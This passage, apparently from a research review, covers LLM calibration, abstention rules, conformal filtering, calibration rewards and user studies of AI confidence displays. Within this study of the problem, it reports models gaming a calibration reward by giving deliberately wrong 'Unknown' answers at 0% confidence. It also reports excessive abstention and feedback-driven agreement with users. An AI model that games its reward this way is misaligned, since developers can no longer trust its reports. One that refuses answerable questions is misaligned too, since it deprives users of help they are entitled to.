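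The check lowers every model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raises every score when the scoring rule is stated. But the table also shows that the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile, since the check helps just as consistently when the model does not know about the penalty. When the stated rule has no penalty, the small gains come from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers because abstaining is pointless.

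Stating the rule helps even without the check. Under a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues found that, with one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

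### Whether models follow the rule

A model can abstain more often without following the stated threshold. Moon tested for this in twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. In half the prompts, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 trivia questions.

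| Prompt | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a far larger effect than the threshold, which made almost no difference. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at higher thresholds. On average, their decisions on 13.5% of the questions were inconsistent across thresholds. For example, a model might decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one, which makes no sense if its confidence stays the same.

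Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be right, then asked whether to give it or abstain. The models only had to compare that probability with the threshold, without estimating their own confidence. They still barely responded to the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Much of the abstention in these tests was needless. Moon took the answers the models gave when told never to abstain and kept only those whose P(True), after a correction based on graded answers, was above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Per hundred questions, the threshold gave roughly 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones, while the "I abstain" line gave 6 right and 1 wrong. With a penalty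 of 1 for each wrong answer, the threshold scores much better.

An outside threshold works well only if its correction is accurate. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and used it on another that included many obscure subjects, a threshold of 0.75 gave worse results than abstaining on every question.

Training a model to follow the rule had mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, the reverse of what the rule requires. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions.

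Larger models may do better, as the four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did, but they can also be too cautious. Moon cites a test by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model abstains based on the risk of error. Evaluators need to vary the threshold and check which answers the model withholds.

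### Search, newer benchmarks and other causes

The theory of pretraining applies less well to models that search the web. The singleton bound assumes that a model has no information about a fact missing from its training text, but a search can supply that fact. The argument about grading still applies, because a search sometimes finds nothing, for example when a person's birthday is not on any web page, and right-or-wrong grading then rewards a guess.

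Even when models can search, whether they abstain depends on more than the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports how models responded when the conversation already contained a claim about the answer. When the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier claim by the assistant lowered abstention by 32 percentage points in a Gemma model. When a user insisted on a claim instead, abstention rose by 41 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Part of that rise may have occurred because the user asked the model to confirm the claim, and the test counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention.

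Some newer tests penalize errors. Besides AA-Omniscience, Horokh and Rizzo mention a net score with an error penalty of 1, which Anthropic used in 2026. But these are additional tests, and Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change. Google DeepMind's FACTS and the published results for HLE-Diamond still use accuracy.

Right-or-wrong benchmarks have not prevented progress, though. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon reached hallucination rates of about 4% while prominent tests still rewarded guessing. These tests create an incentive to guess, but developers choose the rewards they use in training, so they can penalize errors and accept a lower accuracy score.

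Other researchers give different reasons for hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. If "I don't know" counts as a failure to match the truth, this proof is compatible with OpenAI's example of a program that never hallucinates. The SHS paper also names human feedback as a cause, because people who rate responses tend to prefer those that agree with them. If that preference leads a model to repeat users' mistakes, penalties on a factual benchmark may not correct this behavior, since the benchmark's questions usually don't contain mistaken opinions.

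Open rubrics also leave a practical problem unsolved because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. Even a model that followed every stated threshold perfectly would still have to work out for itself that getting an elevator's weight limit wrong is worse than getting an acronym wrong.

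## How to improve calibration

People who can't see inside a model can still correct its confidence figures, filter its answers or make it abstain. Its developer can also train it to report better figures. All the main methods require graded answers.

| Method | Access to the model | Graded data |
|---|---|---|
| Correction after the fact | A confidence figure for each answer | A sample of answers marked right or wrong |
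| Conformal filtering | Text, and a score for each claim | Fifty or more questions, with every claim in the answers marked |
| Claim-level calibration | Text, often several answers per question | A sample of claims marked true or false |
| Calibration rewards | The model's parameters | Thousands of questions whose answers a program can check |

Presenting an answer as user input reduces overconfidence without any graded data, so it makes sense to do that first and then correct the error that remains.

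### Corrections after the fact

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence figure with a single number, T. If a model gives the options of a question raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the corrected probability of option i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

For a single stated confidence c, the equivalent is to divide its log-odds by T:

corrected log-odds = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

A temperature (T) above 1 moves a stated confidence toward 50%, and a T below 1 moves it toward 0% or 100%. To choose T, one tries different values on graded answers and keeps the one with the best Brier or logarithmic score.

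The invented model from the scoring examples gave 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% were right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% were right. Temperature scaling with T = 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so the 90% confidence drops to 75%, which matches the accuracy of those answers. But it also lowers the 60% confidence to 55%, although that needed no correction. The ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.02 instead of to zero because the same T applies to both groups.

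Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a and adds a number b. Here a = 0.39 and b = 0.25 correct both groups. Isotonic regression merges bins using the algorithm that Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed for reliability diagrams, then replaces each confidence figure with the accuracy of its bin. It can fit any pattern in which accuracy rises with confidence, but it needs more data because it estimates each bin's accuracy separately. For example, an accuracy of 75% measured on 100 answers has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

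None of these corrections shows which answers are wrong. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Temperature scaling preserves that order, and so does Platt scaling when a is positive. The example model's AUROC therefore stays at 0.58, and the corrected figures still don't show which 15 of the 60 answers at 75% are wrong. Isotonic regression can merge neighboring figures into ties, which may shift the AUROC slightly, but it cannot separate two answers that started with the same figure.

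Corrections can also make calibration worse. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested temperature and Platt scaling on five models. They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains common misconceptions and false premises. On TruthfulQA, temperature scaling cut the ECE of Mistral, a small open model, from 0.241 to 0.057. On TriviaQA, Platt scaling cut Mistral's ECE from 0.044 to 0.010 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.090 to 0.232. Even the improvement for Mistral was of little use, since its Brier score was 0.250, the same as for stating 50% every time.

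Someone has to grade new answers to find out whether a correction still works. If only 65 of 100 answers with a corrected confidence of 75% are right, the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce one that large less than once in 50 samples. This check is most needed when the subject, language, prompt or model version changes. Moon's correction, for example, worked on one set of trivia questions but failed on another with more obscure subjects.

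### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses graded examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to long answers by deleting the claims most likely to be false. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect n questions of the kind users will ask, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
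2. Mark every claim true or false, and give each one a score. One scoring method samples five more answers and counts how many contain the claim.
3. For each question, find the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
5. For each new question, delete the claims that score below this threshold and join the rest into an answer.

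The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

With 50 questions and an α of 20%, step 4 gives 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the procedure uses the 41st threshold. A new question's threshold is unknown, but if the question comes from the same source as the other 50, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 41/51 (80.4%) chance of being at or below the chosen threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 graded questions, because with fewer the required position would be beyond the end of the list.

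The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. Inaccurate scores only make the filter delete more true claims. The guarantee does require exchangeability, which means that the graded questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. In practice, future questions and answers have to resemble the graded ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and graded the claims themselves. Before filtering, about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share of answers without false claims rose by about 15 percentage points when filtering removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it rose by a similar amount when filtering removed a tenth. Filtering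 reduced one paragraph about a Romanian activist to his years of birth and death, his occupation and where he came from.

The guarantee holds on average over possible questions and possible sets of graded examples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts into halves, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A system with an 80% guarantee could also score well below 80% on one subject if it scored higher on others.

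The method guarantees a maximum error rate across all questions, counting an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. This matters when the method treats each answer as a single claim and either gives or withholds it. If the acceptable error rate is 20% and the system answers only half of the questions, all the errors fall in that half, so up to 40% of its answers could be wrong. Users therefore need to know the share of questions it answers (coverage) and the error rate among those answers (selective risk), as well as the guaranteed rate.

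For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction returns a set of options that includes the right one with a chosen probability. A system can answer when the set has one member and abstain otherwise. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested this method on eight small models with a target of 90%. The sets included the right option 90.2% of the time on average when the settings for generating answers stayed the same, but changing only those settings made the results worse.

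Changing the model can also break the guarantee. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a Qwen model using claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and results again fell well below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the graded examples restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

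None of these tests changed the language. In earlier results, Srey and colleagues' scores separated true statements from false ones much better in English than in Hindi, so a threshold set on English claims could let through more false ones in Hindi. Two signs of trouble are a new graded sample that misses the target and a rising share of empty answers, which is visible without any grading.

Better scores let the filter keep more true claims, and a small model can produce them. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether a source text supports a claim did as well as language models that rated the claims. They estimated that it needed about a thirtieth as much computation as the language model that used the least. It works only when there is a source text to check the claim against.

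### Calibrating each claim

Instead of deleting doubtful claims, a system can show a confidence figure for each one, so that the reader knows which to check. Abbasli and colleagues have one model split an answer into claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. The confidence in a claim is then

m × agreement + (1 − m) × verification

Confidence in a claim can be estimated as a weighted average of agreement and verification. Agreement is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. Verification is the model's stated confidence or, for open models, the average probability of the claim's tokens. If four of five repeated answers contain a claim, verification gives 60%, and the two are weighted equally, the confidence is 70%. Graded examples determine the weights, and temperature or Platt scaling then corrects the resulting confidence.

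On TriviaQA, the method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.090 to 0.006, one of the lowest values in the study. But AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623 and the Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.208, so the new confidence scores were closer to average accuracy overall but less useful for telling wrong answers from right ones. Among three small models, the method lowered ECE for Qwen2.5 from 0.310 to 0.126 but raised it for Llama from 0.046 to 0.200 and for Mistral from 0.044 to 0.123.

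The method did badly on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412, compared with 0.277 without any correction and 0.118 with temperature scaling alone. If a question has a false premise, such as that Einstein failed mathematics, a model that accepts the premise may repeat it with high confidence in every answer, so neither agreement nor verification reveals the error. Evaluators should therefore include false-premise questions in the graded sample and look for claims with high confidence and low accuracy.

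Another method in the comparison has one model question another to expose contradictions. It reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA to 0.112, but Mistral's was 0.997, close to the maximum of 1. Abbasli and colleagues recommend adding either this questioning or a search for evidence, and the Mistral result suggests that search is safer for small models.

Agreement between repeated answers is also unreliable when sources conflict. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a filter that decides whether to block an answer by averaging three signals: whether repeated answers disagree, whether rewording the question changes the answer, and whether the answer shares few words with the supplied text. On ten questions with contradictory sources, the filter let through seven unsupported answers from GPT-4o, which had picked one source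 and kept answering from it. Instructing GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all seven, but also made it refuse one of ten answerable questions.

How well a model follows instructions to abstain or to express its confidence accurately depends on the model. In a test of 100 questions without any source text, GPT-4o followed the instruction to abstain every time, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo did so 62 times. Newer models do not always respond better. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts which help ordinary chat models match their wording to their confidence mostly fail with reasoning models.

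### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q after each answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = z − (q − z)²

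Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 30%, a right answer scores 0.51 and a wrong one −0.09.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
= p² − (q − p)²

The squared gap is zero only when q = p, so honest confidence maximizes the expected reward and the rule is proper. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers more likely to be right, so the rule favors accuracy as well as calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this incentive doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be calibrated.

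Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
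|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on familiar questions by less than one percentage point. Unlike a correction applied afterward, it improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 on familiar questions and from 0.50 to 0.68 on unfamiliar ones. But an ECE of 0.21 is still large, and a reader who trusted the model's confidence on a new subject would often be misled.

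Part of the gain came from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating a figure. Without that step, the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on familiar questions and from 0.21 to 0.26 on unfamiliar ones. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards for the same analysis lowered its ECE on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model's confidence in incompatible answers to the same question should total at most 100%, so a higher total is a sign of miscalibration even when the correct answer is unknown. For the model trained with the calibration reward, the totals stayed close to 100% on familiar questions but exceeded it on unfamiliar ones.

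### Rewards that backfire

Training for calibration should also reward accuracy, because under the Brier penalty alone a model can get a perfect score by giving a nonsense answer and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only this penalty, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

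Including accuracy is not enough if the confidence penalty is too large. With a doubled Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The expected reward for an answer given with calibrated confidence is negative when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever it is more likely to get the question wrong than right. A logarithmic penalty added to the accuracy reward raises that threshold to about 65%.

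Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on questions with missing paragraphs, similar to those that Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% |

The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This would look like good calibration to anyone who checked only the expected calibration error (ECE), so developers also need to watch for a drop in accuracy that is proportionally largest on hard questions. A single test can miss the problem, since doubling the penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it almost to zero on another.

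### Models that state only a few figures

Even with a well-designed reward, a model's stated confidence can stay stuck at a few high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model produces it, so a model that almost never outputs 20% learns very slowly when to do so.

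An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward was 39.1% less accurate on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but only 9.7% less confident on average. Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average target across all the answers is still 40%. The training examples include equal numbers of answers for each target, and the model learns its reasoning only from the right answers.

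With this extra stage, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight non-mathematics sets. Accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on both groups. The stage also improved average calibration and discrimination for the four other reward methods in the study. Without reinforcement learning, it lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions but also reduced AUROC on them from 0.657 to 0.612.

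Another solution is to calculate a model's confidence from token probabilities instead of asking it to write a number. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The model's confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both. Because this figure varies smoothly, training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to generate a better number.

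When Fan and colleagues trained models on programming and tested them on mathematics, their two-token method had an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.170 for Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.335 for a right-or-wrong reward. The two-token method also gave finer control over when a model abstains. It allowed 372 confidence cut-offs, compared with 15 for the written confidence produced with Damani and colleagues' reward. When each model answered the 80% of questions it was most confident about, accuracy was 96.2% with the two-token method and 91.0% with written confidence. Users can benefit from the two-token method only if the developer passes the confidence figure on to them, because the written answer doesn't contain it.

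For both methods, the warning sign is that the model gives the same confidence figure for right and wrong answers. A developer can check for this by counting how many different values the model uses and comparing its average confidence on easy and hard tests.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train for abstention directly by building the error penalty for a confidence threshold t, which is t/(1 − t), into the reward. That teaches one threshold, but users need different ones. Tan and colleagues show how a reward for stated confidence can cover them all. Their reward treats a model that states confidence c as if it had answered at every threshold below c and abstained at every threshold above. It then adds up the resulting scores, giving each threshold a weight w(t):

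reward if right = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
reward if wrong = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

If w(t) is 2(1 − t), these come to 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is Damani and colleagues' reward. Their calibration training therefore also works as abstention training, as long as a program compares the stated confidence with the user's threshold. Using a program means the model doesn't have to apply the threshold itself, which the small models in Moon's tests did badly.

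The choice of weights matters when errors are dangerous. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that states 99% confidence when it should state 95% lowers its average reward by only 0.0016. If every threshold has equal weight, the same exaggeration lowers it by about 0.04, or 25 times as much. Tan and colleagues also tested equal weights, which reduced accuracy on the easy questions in one set of mathematics problems from 53% to 33%. In theory, equal weights give the model no incentive to answer wrongly, so the drop may have occurred because a stricter reward is harder to learn from.

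Training data for abstention should include questions the model can't answer, along with answerable ones to reveal excessive caution. Developers also have to decide how the model should respond to an unanswerable question. Tan and colleagues leave open whether it should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or offer a guess with confidence near 0%. If a grader marks every abstention wrong, the model learns to attach low confidence to "I don't know", even when that is the correct answer.

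## What readers see and how far they rely on it

A developer can train a model to report accurate confidence figures, but these help a reader only if they appear in the answer and affect how the reader uses it. Chatbots rarely show a percentage, so readers have to judge an answer by its wording, which may not reflect the model's confidence. Readers who notice a sign of doubt may still accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

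Even a correct answer may not help the person who asked. The website Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots tested alone found the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots found it less than 35% of the time, no more often than people without a chatbot.

### Whether wrong answers sound uncertain

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether models hedge when nobody asks them how sure they are. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

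The models declined or asked for clarification on 34% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52% of those answers wrong, compared with 39% of their answers to complete questions. They stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions.

Across both versions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56). A reader who checked only the hedged answers would check about a sixth of all answers and find a quarter of the errors, while checking the same number at random would find a sixth of the errors. Of the answers without a hedge, 40% were wrong.

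The 75.3% depends on what counts as a hedge. The researchers counted "I think" and "might", but they put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Some answers they called unhedged may therefore have contained a mild sign of doubt. They also told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

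### Whether wording matches internal confidence

A model may give a wrong answer without a hedge because its internal confidence is too high, or because its confidence is low but the wording doesn't show it. Better calibration of internal confidence fixes only the first problem. Researchers call the match between wording and internal confidence "faithful calibration."

Gani and colleagues measured it in seven models by splitting their written reasoning into steps. A separate model rated how decisive each step sounded (D), and the researchers validated its ratings against human ones. They estimated the internal confidence in each step (C) in three ways: from token probabilities, from activations, and by generating the step ten more times and counting how often the result agreed with the original. With both figures on a scale from 0 to 1, the faithfulness of a step is

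F = 1 − |D − C|

A step that sounds 90% sure when the internal confidence is 60% scores 0.7.

The paper gives its fullest results for two models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, which scored between 0.65 and 0.79 on five sets of questions. A model can score that high without adjusting its wording. For example, if its internal confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and every step sounded 75% sure, its average faithfulness would be about 0.88.

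Correlations show more clearly whether wording follows confidence, but they depend on how the researchers measured confidence. Over whole reasoning texts, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the measure based on token probabilities and at only 0.10 with agreement among repeated steps. Decisiveness was also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 0.67 for decisiveness on legal questions and 0.68 on very hard expert questions, but it got 76% of the legal questions right and only 6% of the expert ones.

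More cautious wording can be less faithful to a model's internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a version trained further on long examples of reasoning. The retrained model wrote more hesitations and corrections, and its decisiveness on graduate-level questions was 0.46, down from 0.80. But its internal confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from 0.74 to 0.79, and its faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.60. These scores cover the reasoning rather than the final answer, so they are only indirect evidence of what a reader of the answer would see.

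Replacing hedging words with percentages may not improve calibration. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers and hedging words, and stated percentages were the worst. The paper also notes that people take a word such as "probably" to mean a range of probabilities, so hedging can match a confidence figure only roughly.

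### What readers think the model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's responses convey its confidence to readers. They showed 122 people a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation but no confidence figure, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The table compares how well the models' internal confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

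| Model | Questions | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers used to easier questions may have expected higher accuracy.

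In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers trusted the answers less when the wording was less certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The matched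 wording helped readers see which answers to doubt, but most didn't know enough to find a better one.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Access to a chatbot makes people less willing to abstain from answering. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 participants six questions about small details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so they could separate the effect of having advice from the benefit of good advice.

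In the first four experiments, participants could ask for the model's answer, but in the last it appeared automatically. In three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
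| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, participants got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI advice. The advice therefore led people to give wrong answers even to questions they would otherwise have got right.

The second experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI and with no money at stake, their average confidence was 30 and they got 28% right, so they were well calibrated on average if we read the scale as a probability. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and they got 10% right.

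People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In the third experiment, the incentive reduced average requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of right answers with AI from 11% to 16%. But relying on the AI still lost people money. In the second experiment, participants with AI and money at stake got 17% right and declined 2%, for an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for those without AI.

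These experiments do not show that chatbots usually make people less accurate. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got most of the film questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one. The researchers did not test whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct.

### Percentages, labels and highlights

A good display of uncertainty makes readers reject more wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. The second condition matters most when the model is accurate. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a warning leads readers to reject 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. Readers who discard the rejected answers avoid five errors but lose nine correct answers. For them, the warning is worthwhile only if an error does at least 1.8 times as much harm as losing a correct answer. If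 readers look up the rejected answers instead, the drawback is having to do 14 searches.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty in an experiment with 192 people. Each participant saw eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and decided whether to accept each answer. They could follow links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or words highlighted in darker red where the model was less certain.

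| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Single score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Scored steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, with increases for both right and wrong answers. With a single score, people agreed less with right answers and slightly more with wrong ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

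The diagram barely changed agreement, but it made people check less. They followed links on 32% of the questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They may have judged the answer from the scores instead of looking for outside evidence, which is risky when the scores are poor. The researchers suggest that the model's overconfidence may explain why the displays did not help. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to well-calibrated scores.

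In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, but measured people's opinions of an answer instead of their decisions. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Different groups saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, icons with matching wording, or no indicator.

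The choice of indicator made little difference to trust. Labels and source icons produced about 0.15 standard deviations more trust than percentages. These comparisons combine participants who saw high confidence with those who saw low confidence, so opposite effects may have partly canceled out. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

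Percentages may also mean different things to different readers. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Developers who show a percentage should explain it, for example by stating that about 85 of 100 answers with this score are right.

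The wording of a hedge can change how far readers rely on an answer, and studies of highlighting have found mixed effects. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In Villavicencio and colleagues' own experiment, highlighting increased agreement, so developers cannot assume that it will make readers more cautious.

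### Withholding some answers

When an AI abstains on some questions, this affects how people treat the answers it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with advice from an AI. One group got no advice on two of the first six decisions, and read in the instructions that the AI advised only when its input would be useful. The other group got advice every time. On the last two decisions, both groups got the same kind of advice, with the AI always recommending a good option that the participant had not chosen.

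| Participants | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

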